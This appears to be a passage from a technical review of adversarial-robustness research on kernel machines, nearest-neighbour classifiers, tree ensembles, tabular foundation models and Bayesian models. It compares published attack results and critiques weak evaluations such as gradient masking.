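To separate robustness from clean accuracy, they also took images that every model classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that fooled each model. They used 388 images from FashionMNIST, 423 from KMNIST and 479 from QMNIST. For the median KMNIST image, fooling kernel logistic regression took nearly twice as large a change as fooling the adversarially trained networks. This comparison is fairer because it doesn't depend on a single large attack budget. However, the search may miss smaller changes, so the measured distances may be too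 large.

Yadav and colleagues also devised a form of adversarial training for kernel machines. Finding the worst input for each training example is difficult, so they approximate the score near the example with a straight line. An ℓ∞ attacker can then move the score by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient, as with a linear classifier. They add this amount to the loss as a penalty. The resulting machines were the most robust in the image-by-image test, but training one on ten classes took about 24 hours, compared with 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet and 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression. The adversarially trained kernel machines had a clean accuracy of 88.4% on KMNIST.

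### Checks for gradient masking

To check for gradient masking, Yadav and colleagues also ran a black-box attack called SPSA, which estimates the gradient from pairs of random nudges.

For most of the kernel machines SPSA did less damage than PGD, so there was no sign of masking. Gaussian logistic regression on FashionMNIST at 8/255 kept 78.5% under SPSA and 72.3% under PGD. The exception was a family called random-feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel machine by replacing the kernel with a large number of randomly chosen waves. These are much faster to run because their cost doesn't grow with the training set. A Laplacian version with 50,000 features gave these results on KMNIST:

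| Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 2/255 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| 8/255 | 84.6 | 30.1 |
| 20/255 | 81.1 | 8.6 |
| 40/255 | 71.2 | 8.1 |

At a perturbation size of 20/255, this classifier does worse than guessing, though it would have ranked among the most robust models in the comparison if tested with PGD alone. Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the random waves. For the Laplacian kernel, the wave frequencies come from a distribution with very heavy tails, so a few waves oscillate extremely fast. The slope of a fast wave is almost useless for predicting the score a short distance away. Gaussian random-feature classifiers have far fewer such waves and showed no masking. They also became more robust as the number of features grew, contrary to an earlier theoretical prediction that extra features would reduce robustness.

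The example is a reason to check the 73.4% figure, because a figure of 71.2% under PGD, at the same budget and on the same images, turned out to be 8.1%. The published SPSA results for Gaussian logistic regression show no gradient masking on FashionMNIST or QMNIST, which makes masking less likely on KMNIST. But they don't cover KMNIST, so the 73.4% figure, the most remarkable in the study, has no published check.

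SPSA is also a limited check, because each of its gradient estimates averaged only 16 random directions, or 32 for logistic regression, in a space with 784 dimensions. An attack this noisy would often do less damage than PGD even against a model with somewhat misleading gradients. It exposed severe masking in the random features but could easily miss a milder case.

### Why earlier studies found support vector machines fragile

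Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 thesis in which Wang tested support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels and found that neither was robust. They also cite 2017 work in which Han and Rubinstein made Gaussian support vector machines substantially more robust by carefully reducing the smoothness of the kernel. The two findings are compatible because changing the length scale σ can almost completely change how a kernel machine behaves.

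Suppose the nearest training example with the right label is at distance 7 from the input and the nearest with the wrong label is at distance 8. With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the first similarity is exp(15/(2σ²)) times the second. When σ = 1, this factor is about 1,800, so the nearest example practically determines the answer, and an attacker has to move the input close to an example from another class. When σ = 4, the factor is only 1.6, and thousands of more distant examples also influence the answer. With σ larger still, the kernel varies so gently across the data that the machine behaves much like a linear or low-degree polynomial classifier, which is easy to fool when the evidence is spread thinly over many input features.

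The measurements partly support this explanation. With the Laplacian kernel, Yadav and colleagues found that shorter length scales generally gave higher robust accuracy under strong attacks, sometimes with lower clean accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel, the pattern was less regular and varied between data sets. With squared error, they also tested a family of kernels that become smoother from the Laplacian to the Gaussian. Robust accuracy fell with increasing smoothness on three data sets but showed no clear trend on FashionMNIST. Under the logistic loss, however, the Gaussian kernel was more robust than the Laplacian overall, so smoothness alone cannot explain the ranking.

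The results for their own Gaussian support vector machine partly support the pessimistic view. In the appendix tables, it is less accurate than LeNet on KMNIST at every non-zero perturbation budget up to 40/255, and its accuracy on FashionMNIST falls to 8.3% at 20/255. A researcher who tested only that model on KMNIST could reasonably conclude that kernel machines are no safer than networks.

### Attacking nearest neighbours through the geometry of their cells

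A nearest-neighbour classifier gives PGD no gradient to follow, but for a single neighbour an attacker can calculate the smallest successful change directly. Let a be the example nearest to the input x, and let b be an example with a different label. The points equally far from a and b form a flat surface, and its distance from x is

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖).

If x is 5 from a and 7 from b, and the two examples are 8 apart, this distance is 24/16 = 1.5. Crossing the surface may not change the answer, because some third example with the right label may be closer to the new point than b is. To change the answer by way of b, the attacker must enter b's cell, the region closer to b than to any other training example. Each comparison with another example gives one linear inequality, so finding the point of the cell closest to x is a quadratic programming problem, which standard software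 solves exactly. Yang and colleagues obtain the exact robustness radius this way.

The calculation becomes impractical with more neighbours. A vote among five neighbours divides the space into regions according to which five training examples are closest, and 2,000 examples contain about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ different sets of five. Yang and colleagues therefore search only a limited number of nearby regions.

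Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, replace the nearest-neighbour vote with a smooth score that gradient descent can optimise. They choose a few training examples from a wrong class and a few from the right one. The score improves as the input moves to where the wrong-class examples are closer than the k-th nearest neighbour and the right-class examples are farther away. The input's neighbours change as it moves, so the attack periodically chooses new examples and recalculates the distance to the k-th neighbour. It also restarts from several nearby images of the wrong class to avoid getting stuck.

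They compared the methods on 3s and 5s from MNIST with 1,000 training images of each digit. The distances are average ℓ2 changes:

| Neighbours | Yang and colleagues | Sitawarin and Wagner's earlier attack | Their 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 (30 hours, exact) | 3.43 (1 minute) | 2.75 (5 minutes) |
| 3 | 2.99 (11 hours, approximate) | 3.91 (1 minute) | 2.97 (5 minutes) |
| 5 | 3.25 (44 hours, approximate) | 3.98 (1 minute) | 3.09 (5 minutes) |

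The earlier attack overestimated the robustness of the single-neighbour classifier by 39%. The newer attack still overestimates it by 11%, and this is the only classifier in the table with an exact value for comparison. The rise in measured robustness from 2.97 with three neighbours to 3.09 with five might therefore reflect a harder search rather than a more robust classifier.

An ℓ2 change of 2.48 is equivalent to moving every pixel of an MNIST image by about 22 brightness steps. Sitawarin and Wagner did not measure a neural network on the same task. The closest figure is from Gilmer and colleagues, whose MNIST network had errors at an average distance of 1.3. This suggests that fooling the nearest-neighbour classifier takes a change roughly twice as large, but the comparison is loose because the network had to separate ten digits instead of two, and each extra class gives an attacker another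 wrong answer to aim for.

Plain nearest neighbours work poorly on complex images because the pixel distance between two photographs is a weak indicator of whether they show the same thing. Some researchers therefore look for neighbours among a neural network's internal features. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked such classifiers in *AdvKNN* by training a small network to imitate the neighbours' votes and following its gradient. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 1.0% on MNIST and from 88.4% to 9.3% on SVHN.

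These results are weak evidence about nearest-neighbour classifiers themselves. An ordinary gradient attack, without the imitation network, had already reduced accuracy on MNIST to 2.1%. If an attacker can move an image's features close to those of another class, voting among neighbours in that feature space offers little protection. Sitawarin and Wagner attacked three defences of this type and found that none appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network.

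### Searching the leaves of a tree

A decision tree has no useful gradient either, but each of its leaves covers a simple box in the input space. Suppose a tree approves a loan if the applicant's income is above 30,000 and their debt is below 15,000. An applicant with an income of 31,000 and a debt of 12,000 moves into a leaf labelled "refuse" if their income falls by 1,000 or their debt rises by 3,000. An attacker who knows the tree can list every leaf with a different answer, measure the distance from the input to each leaf's box and choose the closest.

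An ensemble is harder because the attacker must choose one leaf in every tree, and the chosen boxes must all overlap so that a single input can reach them. A hundred trees with 64 leaves each have about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid listing them by using a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises over both yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities. One yes-or-no variable records the outcome of each threshold test, and constraints keep the outcomes consistent. For example, an income below 20,000 must also be below 30,000. Further constraints select exactly one leaf per tree and require the total score to cross the decision boundary. The solver finds the smallest change to the input that satisfies all the constraints.

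On handwritten digits, both boosted trees and random forests were extremely easy to fool. This is unsurprising, because training chooses thresholds that separate the labels well, even if they lie very close to many real inputs. A small change to an input crosses only a few thresholds in any single tree, but it may cross enough across the ensemble to reverse their combined prediction. Because the experiment did not use an exact search against the deep network, it gives stronger evidence that tree ensembles are vulnerable than that they are more vulnerable than networks.

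### Attacks on tables of records

Tree ensembles are most often used on tabular data, such as loan applications and medical records, where each column has its own meaning. An attacker cannot change these values freely. For example, an age cannot be negative, and a monthly repayment must agree with the size and length of the loan.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models under such constraints. The nine include XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, five neural networks designed for tables, and the tabular foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Developers train tabular foundation models in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. A user then gives the model labelled rows from a new table as context, and it predicts labels for further rows without more training.

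The main attack starts with a version of PGD that penalises constraint violations and repairs them after each step. It then runs a genetic search, which combines and mutates a population of altered rows and favours those that fool the model with small, permissible changes. The genetic search needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on trees.

Djilani and colleagues measured accuracy only on rows whose true label was the positive class. The table gives this accuracy before and after the attack:

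| Model | Credit (LCLD) | Phishing (URL) | Intensive care (WIDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG (network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| RLN (network) | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| TabNet (network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
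| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

The paper's introduction gives 8.5% instead of 9.0% for TabPFNv2 on the credit data. With either figure, the foundation models are about as fragile there as XGBoost and far more fragile than STG, the most robust of the specialised networks. The networks range from 0.0% to 52.6%, so a bank can infer almost nothing about how easily an applicant could fool a model from the fact that it is a network. The random forest ranks second on the credit and phishing data but second to last on the intensive-care data.

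Some of these figures are loose upper bounds. They come from 100 rounds of genetic search, and for the two foundation models on the phishing data, increasing the search from 50 rounds to 200 more than halved the robust accuracy.

The transfer results show a larger overestimate of robustness. Djilani and colleagues tested the rows altered to attack each model on all the other models. On the credit data, rows altered to attack a network called VIME reduced the random forest's accuracy to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under the direct attack. The forest's apparent advantage over XGBoost was therefore an artefact of the direct attack. A forest has no gradient, so that attack relied entirely on the genetic search, which missed many changes that a gradient attack on a network had found.

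Transfer depended heavily on the pair of models and the data:

- Rows made against VIME reduced TabICL to 8.8% on the credit data, slightly below the 10.1% from attacking TabICL directly.
- On the intensive-care data, rows made against TabNet reduced the random forest to 11.9%, almost as low as the direct attack, but left XGBoost at 67.4%.
- Rows made against the random forest had no measurable effect on RLN or STG on the intensive-care data.

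An attacker may also know which foundation model a company uses without knowing the labelled rows the company supplied as context. On the credit data, an attacker with a random tenth of those rows reduced TabPFNv2's score from 59.6% to 46.0%. An attacker with a separate sample of 10,000 rows from the same source reduced it to 32.6%, and one with the exact rows reduced it to 9.2%. Keeping the context secret therefore helped on the credit data, but it helped much less on the intensive-care data, where the corresponding figures were 36.9%, 35.4% and 30.8%.

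How a model was trained can matter more than its type. After adversarial training, RLN's robust accuracy on the credit data rose from 0.0% to 63.0%. For the foundation models, Djilani and colleagues left the weights unchanged and replaced some rows of the context with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. This raised TabPFNv2's robust accuracy from 9.0% to 41.2%. Both gains may overstate the improvement in robustness, because a model can score well on positive rows by predicting "positive" more often. After adversarial training, TabNet scored 0% on clean rows of the credit data and 98.4% on those of the intensive-care data, which looks more like a change in how often it predicts "positive" than in its robustness.

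Yadav and colleagues ran a smaller test on tables with a different attack that also respects constraints. It compared a fully connected network, kernel ridge regression and a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly refits a kernel machine and gives more weight to the inputs that most affect its output. At a budget of 0.03, the accuracies were:

| Data | Network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
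|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 38.1 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| Bank marketing | 80.8 | 85.6 | 66.2 |
| Adult (income) | 61.3 | 45.4 | 33.7 |

Each model ranks first once. The figures also cover only the altered examples that satisfied the constraints, so the three models in a row of the table may not have been tested on the same cases. The figures therefore offer little support for a general ranking.

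### Changing the labelled rows instead of the input

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) also compared TabPFNv2 with XGBoost, in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, but used a different kind of attack. They altered the labelled rows that TabPFNv2 receives as context and retrained XGBoost on the same altered rows. Most of their manipulations therefore amount to poisoning the training data, and they do not show how easily someone could fool either model by changing one loan application.

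The average accuracies over 49 data sets were:

| Manipulation | TabPFNv2 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| Adding noisy rows | 84.5 | 82.1 |
| Flipping the labels of rows in dense regions | 82.8 | 78.2 |
| Flipping the labels of rows near the decision boundary | 84.3 | 81.9 |
| Replacing each value with its rank in the column | 75.6 | 73.7 |
| Shrinking the directions in which the data vary most and stretching the rest | 79.6 | 75.8 |

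TabPFNv2 stays ahead throughout, but it started 2.6 points ahead, so the change from each model's own starting accuracy is more informative. Flipping labels in dense regions lowered XGBoost's accuracy by 4.6 points and TabPFNv2's by 2.6. Replacing values with ranks lowered XGBoost's by 9.1 points and TabPFNv2's by 9.8.

Biloš and colleagues chose the dense-region attack because TabPFNv2 behaves roughly as if it takes a weighted vote among the labelled rows most similar to the new row. A wrong label on a row that resembles many others should then spoil many votes. The attack did harm TabPFNv2, but it did more harm to XGBoost, which takes no such vote. On a smaller group of 24 data sets, an ordinary neural network trained on the altered rows lost 2.8 points, TabPFNv2 lost 3.9 and XGBoost lost 4.8.

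The rank result is odd, because trees depend only on the order of the values in a column. If the researchers had ranked all the rows together, XGBoost's results should hardly have changed. Its nine-point loss suggests that the labelled and new rows ended up on different scales. If so, the test measures a mismatch between training and use more than sensitivity to a small change. The researchers also describe the last manipulation in the table inconsistently, once as altering only the new rows and once as rescaling the labelled and new rows together.

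Biloš and colleagues also tested moving the labelled rows only in directions that a linear model ignores. They scaled each column to a standard deviation of 1, then moved the rows by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1. By design, the linear model's accuracy did not change, while TabPFNv2's fell by 4.7 points. This attack is closer to an adversarial example than flipping labels is, because it limits the size of the change, but the attacker still has to control the training data.

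### Whether the differences survive on harder data

Attackers have fooled every class of learner in these experiments, usually with changes too small to alter the right answer, but some classes are more vulnerable than others on particular data sets. On FashionMNIST, the gap between kernel machines and ordinary convolutional networks is too large and consistent to dismiss. At 8/255, 40 points or more separated LeNet from most of the kernel machines. The gap is larger for some pairs of clothing types. Gaussian logistic regression was 70 points ahead of a fully connected network at telling T-shirts from bags at 20/255.

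The gap shrinks or disappears on photographs. Yadav and colleagues tested five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, such as aeroplanes against frogs and dogs against ships. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five pairs, by up to about 4 points. They had no clear advantage over LeNet under ℓ2 attacks, and LeNet was more robust under ℓ∞ attacks. Separating two classes is easier than the usual ten-class task, so the kernel machines' clean accuracy is probably higher here than it would be on all ten classes.

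On SVHN, a harder image set of photographed house numbers, a change that made a kernel machine more accurate also made it less robust to larger attacks. A basic Gaussian kernel machine classified 62.6% of clean images correctly, far below the 89.9% that a small network reached in the experiments of Li and colleagues. A recursive feature machine, which uses the same kernel but also learns which inputs matter, reached 82.5%. Under attacks of size 2/255, it was still more accurate than the basic machine, at 56.6% compared with 53.9%, but at 8/255 its accuracy fell to 21.3% while the basic machine's was 34.4%. Learning which inputs matter made the machine more accurate on clean images but also gave the attacker more effective inputs to change. Laplacian machines also became less robust with each further round of this learning on simpler image sets.

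Yadav and colleagues list several limitations of their study, including the simplicity of the data, the restriction to norm-bounded changes to images, and the lack of any proof that kernel machines are more robust. They defend the simple data by arguing that a small kernel machine is a sensible choice for simple tasks. This is a fair defence for tasks such as sorting images of clothing, but it doesn't apply to tasks that only a deep network can do well. No kernel machine, nearest-neighbour classifier or forest in these experiments is accurate enough on those tasks for its robustness to be worth comparing.

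## Experiments that attack Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian model averages the predictions of many functions that fit the training data. These predictions tend to agree on inputs like those in the training set and differ on unfamiliar ones. If an attacker's changes make an image unlike anything in the training data, the errors of individual functions might therefore cancel, leaving the average prediction right, or the predictions might differ so much that the system can refuse to answer. Bayesian brittleness comes from changes to the model rather than to the input, so it does not show whether averaging protects against these attacks.

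Researchers use entropy to distinguish disagreement between explanations from ordinary ambiguity. Entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even choice between two labels. Suppose half of the networks in a Bayesian neural network are certain that a digit is a 3 and the other half are certain that it is an 8. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0. The difference, called epistemic uncertainty, is 1 bit here and measures how much the networks disagree. If every network instead gives each label a probability of 50%, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each network's own prediction. The difference is then 0 because the networks agree that the image is ambiguous.

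### Conditions that rule out confident mistakes

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that a Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. A prediction is called confident here if its probability is above 90%. A prediction of exactly 90% has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

- The network is certain and correct about every training example and every harmless variation of one, such as a shifted copy of the same digit.
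- Each of these points has a small ball around it in which the network stays confident and correct. Outside all the balls, its epistemic uncertainty is above 0.47 bits.

The balls exist because the network's output varies continuously with its input. Outside the balls, the entropy of the averaged prediction is at least as large as the epistemic uncertainty, so no label has a probability above 90%. Every input is therefore either close to a known example and classified correctly, or classified without confidence.

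The theorem rules out only confident mistakes. An attacker who gets a wrong answer with 70% confidence has still succeeded unless the system rejects such answers. The theorem also depends mainly on its condition on uncertainty, which assumes that the network becomes uncertain exactly where its confidence stops being reliable. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that any such network exists.

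The balls could also be so small that the network rejects most genuine inputs, so the proof needs the harmless variations. A network that ignores rotation needs only one training example from each of Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres, but nobody can write down every harmless variation of a photograph of a cat.

Gal and Smith tested the idea on artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. They approximated the posterior over the network's weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples the posterior accurately if run for long enough. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, it changed the Bayesian network's label on 14% of images, compared with 52% for an ordinary network. With a limit of 0.2, the figures were 32% and 97%. The attack drew a new network from the posterior for each gradient, so each step targeted one network instead of the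 average. Part of the Bayesian network's advantage may therefore come from the noise this added to the attack.

Gal and Smith also tested Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that takes less computation than HMC. It switches off random units at each prediction and treats the varying outputs as samples from a posterior. Dropout left "holes", regions far from the training data where its uncertainty was almost zero but HMC's was high. They searched for these holes without using gradients and found meaningless images that the network classified with high confidence. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes.

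### Why harmful gradients might cancel

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives a different reason to expect robustness. Real images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. In a simple task with the same property, two inputs are always equal, so all the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. A network that fits perfectly has zero loss everywhere on the line, so its loss gradient has no component along the line. The gradient may still have a large component across the line, because there are no training examples off the line to constrain it.

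For every such network, another fits the data equally well but has the opposite gradient across the line. If the posterior gives both the same weight, their gradients cancel, so the averaged gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow.

Even if an opposite network exists, it may not get the same weight. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), the same six researchers describe the cancellation in their earlier paper as a conjecture. They prove a version of it using the fact that an extremely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process.

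A Gaussian process's average prediction is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. Suppose each similarity depends only on distance and all the examples lie on a single line. If an attacker moves an input a distance t off the line at right angles, its squared distance to each example rises from d² to d² + t². The slope of t² is zero at t = 0, so the prediction's gradient at right angles to the line is also zero there.

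With a Gaussian kernel, moving an image a distance t at right angles to the flat surface containing the training data multiplies its similarity to every training image by the same factor, exp(−t²/2σ²). The score shrinks but keeps its sign, so the label cannot change. This protection is not specifically Bayesian, because kernel ridge regression makes the same average prediction. Yet the Gaussian-kernel version that Yadav and colleagues tested did badly under a large attack on KMNIST. Either the images did not lie on a flat surface, or the attacker found directions along it that changed the label.

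The proof's other assumptions also hold only roughly for trained networks:

| Assumption | Real networks and attacks |
|---|---|
| Unlimited width | Layers have hundreds or thousands of units |
| An average over the exact posterior | Researchers average a limited number of approximate samples |
| Data on a flat surface | Images of a rotating object trace out a curve |
| Almost no loss anywhere on the surface | Networks still misclassify some unchanged images |
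| An input exactly on the surface | PGD usually leaves the surface with its first step, and may start off it |

A very small gradient may not stop an attack either, because ℓ∞ attacks use only the gradient's sign. Even if the gradient is exactly zero at the original image, the model may give a different answer a short distance away. The theorem explains why following the gradient might fail, as also happens under gradient masking, but it does not prove that there are no adversarial examples.

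### Tests that seemed to confirm the theory

Bortolussi and colleagues observed the cancellation on the two-input problem. The average gradient across the line was 0.013 for a Bayesian network with 512 hidden units, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same size. With 16 units the figures were 0.056 and 0.434, so the average gradient also shrank with width in the ordinary network.

For images, Carbone and colleagues compared gradient attacks with random noise of the same size, at a budget of 0.1. They approximated the posterior either with HMC or with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to it. Accuracies are in per cent:

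| Data and approximation | Random noise | One gradient step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, random noise reduced accuracy more than either attack did. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had cancelled, but it is also a standard sign of gradient masking. The PGD figures are far too high as estimates of robustness, because robust accuracy cannot be 97% at a budget where random noise reduces accuracy to 85%.

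Bortolussi and colleagues later attacked networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. At a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, PGD failed on 86% of images for the HMC network, 51% for the variational network and 33% for the ordinary one. The HMC network was the least accurate on clean images, at 91.4% compared with 98.4% for the ordinary network. Across more than 1,000 networks, more accurate HMC networks tended to be more robust to a single-step gradient attack, while more accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust.

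They also used ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from small differences in the output, and again found the Bayesian networks more robust. This does not completely rule out masking. If a network is so confident that the computer rounds its outputs to exactly 0 or 1, a small change to the input may make no measurable difference to the output, so ZOO can't estimate the gradient either.

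### What corrected attacks found

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the published code behind several claims of Bayesian robustness and found errors that had weakened the attacks.

One error was to average the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. Suppose ten networks each give the right label a probability of 0.99. If an attack reduces this to 10⁻¹⁰ for one network and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average loss rises from 0.01 to 2.3, but the averaged probability is 0.89, so the answer is still right. An attack that reduces all ten probabilities to 0.4 raises the average loss to only 0.92, but in a two-class task it makes the answer wrong. Maximising the average loss therefore favours the first attack, although only the second changes the answer.

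Another error was applying the softmax function, which converts a network's raw scores into probabilities, twice. Standard attack software is designed to take raw scores and apply softmax itself, but a Bayesian network's output is already an average of probabilities. The second softmax makes these probabilities much more even, which weakens the gradient that the attack follows. In a ten-class task, a probability of 100% becomes 23%, and the nine zeros become 8.5% each.

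Carbone and colleagues' networks also produced such large raw scores that the computed gradient was zero for many images. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while constructing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the unaltered network. Croce and Hein had used much the same method to expose gradient masking in an ordinary network.

After these corrections, PGD reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST from 95.9% to 2.2% and the variational network's from 97.4% to 0.1%. The fall from the published 97% to 2.2% overstates the effect of the errors, because the new test used a larger perturbation budget (0.3) than the original (0.1).

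Feng and colleagues also re-examined a 2021 defence that adds a penalty during training. The original PGD test attacked one randomly chosen network at a time, with steps tens of thousands of times larger than the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.16, measured robust accuracy fell from 11.4% to 4.2% when they corrected the test.

Their own comparison is better evidence, because it uses the same convolutional design and the same attack for Bayesian and ordinary networks. PGD took 40 steps and averaged ten posterior samples at each one. The accuracies were:

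| Training method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 0.3 | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 0.6 | 92.3 | 6.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 5.4 |
| Variational, over weights | 99.2 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Variational, over functions | 99.3 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 1.1 | 92.3 | 8.0 |

The ordinary network did slightly better on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of size 8/255, three larger Bayesian networks had accuracies between 4.2% and 5.3%, and an ordinary network had 4.7%.

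These budgets are large enough to defeat almost any network without adversarial training, so they could hide a modest Bayesian advantage. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks at smaller budgets while varying the training settings. Robust accuracy varied widely with the settings and the random starting weights, but the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage. A small benefit remains possible, but one as large as the earlier papers reported is very unlikely.

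### How posterior samples guide an attacker

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) introduces an attack that works on a wide range of Bayesian models, including those whose posterior has no formula. The attacker only needs to draw samples from the posterior and calculate how likely an outcome is under each sampled model.

Suppose the attacker wants the average prediction μ(x′) to reach a target G. The attack minimises (μ(x′) − G)², whose gradient is

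2(μ(x′) − G) ∇μ(x′).

To estimate ∇μ(x′), the attacker draws parameter values γ from the posterior, simulates an outcome y from each, and averages

y ∇ log π(y | x′, γ),

where π(y | x′, γ) is the probability density of y. The gradient of its logarithm gives the direction in which to change the input to make that outcome more likely. Weighting by y makes the average point towards inputs with larger outcomes. The attacker estimates μ(x′) from a separate batch of samples, because using the same batch twice would put the same random errors in both factors and bias the result. The attacker then steps against the estimated gradient and otherwise proceeds as in PGD.

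Their simplest example is a linear regression with two inputs. The data follow y = −x₁ + 2x₂ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the model learns from 700 examples. Both weights have standard normal priors, and the exact posterior has a formula. The posterior for each weight is centred close to the true value, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. For a linear model, the gradient of the average prediction is the vector of average weights, here about (−1, 2).

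For the input (0.5, 0), the model predicts −0.5. If an attacker wants a prediction of 3, the most efficient change is in the direction (−1, 2), which has length √5, so the attacker must move the input by 3.5/√5, or about 1.57. The new input is (−0.2, 1.4), and the prediction is 0.2 + 2.8 = 3. Arce and colleagues report that a change of about 0.3 was enough, but by their formula, that change would move the prediction by only 0.67 with these weights.

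Averaging over the posterior does not protect against attack here because nearly every sample has almost the same weights. Gradients cancel only where they differ between samples, so an attacker can use any direction the samples' gradients share.

The true average outcome at (−0.2, 1.4) is also 3, so the altered input is not strictly an adversarial example. The attack would matter if someone falsely reported those values. With many inputs, the model has the same weakness as an ordinary linear model.

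On real data, much smaller changes were effective. Arce and colleagues fitted a Bayesian linear regression, again with an exact posterior, to California house prices. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 raised its typical error from 0.80 to 2.31. They also attacked a small Bayesian neural network that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. A change of 0.7 raised the predicted probability that one wine would score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

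### Attacking the stated uncertainty

An attacker may also want to change how certain the model appears. In the attack by Arce and colleagues, the attacker chooses a full target distribution for the outcome and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the model's prediction. The gradient of this divergence involves a ratio of two averages, and estimating the ratio from a small batch of samples introduces bias. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by adding randomly chosen corrections, each of which compares the estimate from a large batch with the estimates from its two halves. They divide each correction by the probability of choosing it.

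The regression shows when such an attack can work. After n typical training examples, the variance of the prediction is about

1 + (x₁² + x₂²)/(n + 1).

Noise contributes 1 to the variance, which the attacker cannot change, and the rest comes from uncertainty about the weights. With 700 examples, raising the variance from about 1 to 4 requires moving the input about 46 units from the origin, while nearly all the data lie within 4 units of it. With ten examples, 5.7 units would be enough. Arce and colleagues attacked the ten-example model at (0.43, 0.33) with a budget of 2. By this formula, the variance would reach only about 1.6. They also found that quadrupling the variance would require moving the input well beyond the training data.

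### When uncertainty exposes an attack

If unfamiliar inputs raise a model's uncertainty, rejecting uncertain predictions might catch adversarial examples. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues tested this in *How Wrong Am I?* (2017), using Gaussian process classifiers on four two-class tasks: telling 3s from 8s, 1s from 9s, malicious PDF files from harmless ones, and spam from ordinary email. They differentiated the kernel to find which direction to change an input, and also used altered inputs made for other models.

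Attacks that changed every input value often altered the uncertainty, sometimes more when the changes were larger, but attacks that changed only a few values often had little effect on it. On the 3s and 8s, the classifier mislabelled many altered images, yet its uncertainty hardly changed. The uncertainty also changed little on the PDF files, but the classifier still labelled most of the altered files correctly, so there were few mistakes to detect.

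Grosse and colleagues then rejected any input whose uncertainty or average score fell outside the range that covered 95% of unaltered inputs. This filter worked fairly well on spam, gave mixed results on 1s and 9s, and worked poorly on the other two tasks. Even on spam, it missed the attacks of Carlini and Wagner, which search for the smallest successful change.

A Gaussian process can be fooled without becoming uncertain, because its uncertainty mainly reflects how close the input is to training examples. In Gaussian process regression, with the kernel and noise level fixed, the variance does not depend on the training labels. An attack can therefore move an image from a region of 3s to a neighbouring region of 8s without raising the variance, if there are plenty of training examples on both sides.

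These attacks were not designed to keep the model's uncertainty low. In a 2018 follow-up, Grosse and colleagues attacked the prediction and the uncertainty together, and Feng and colleagues credit that work with first showing that attackers could defeat this kind of Bayesian detection.

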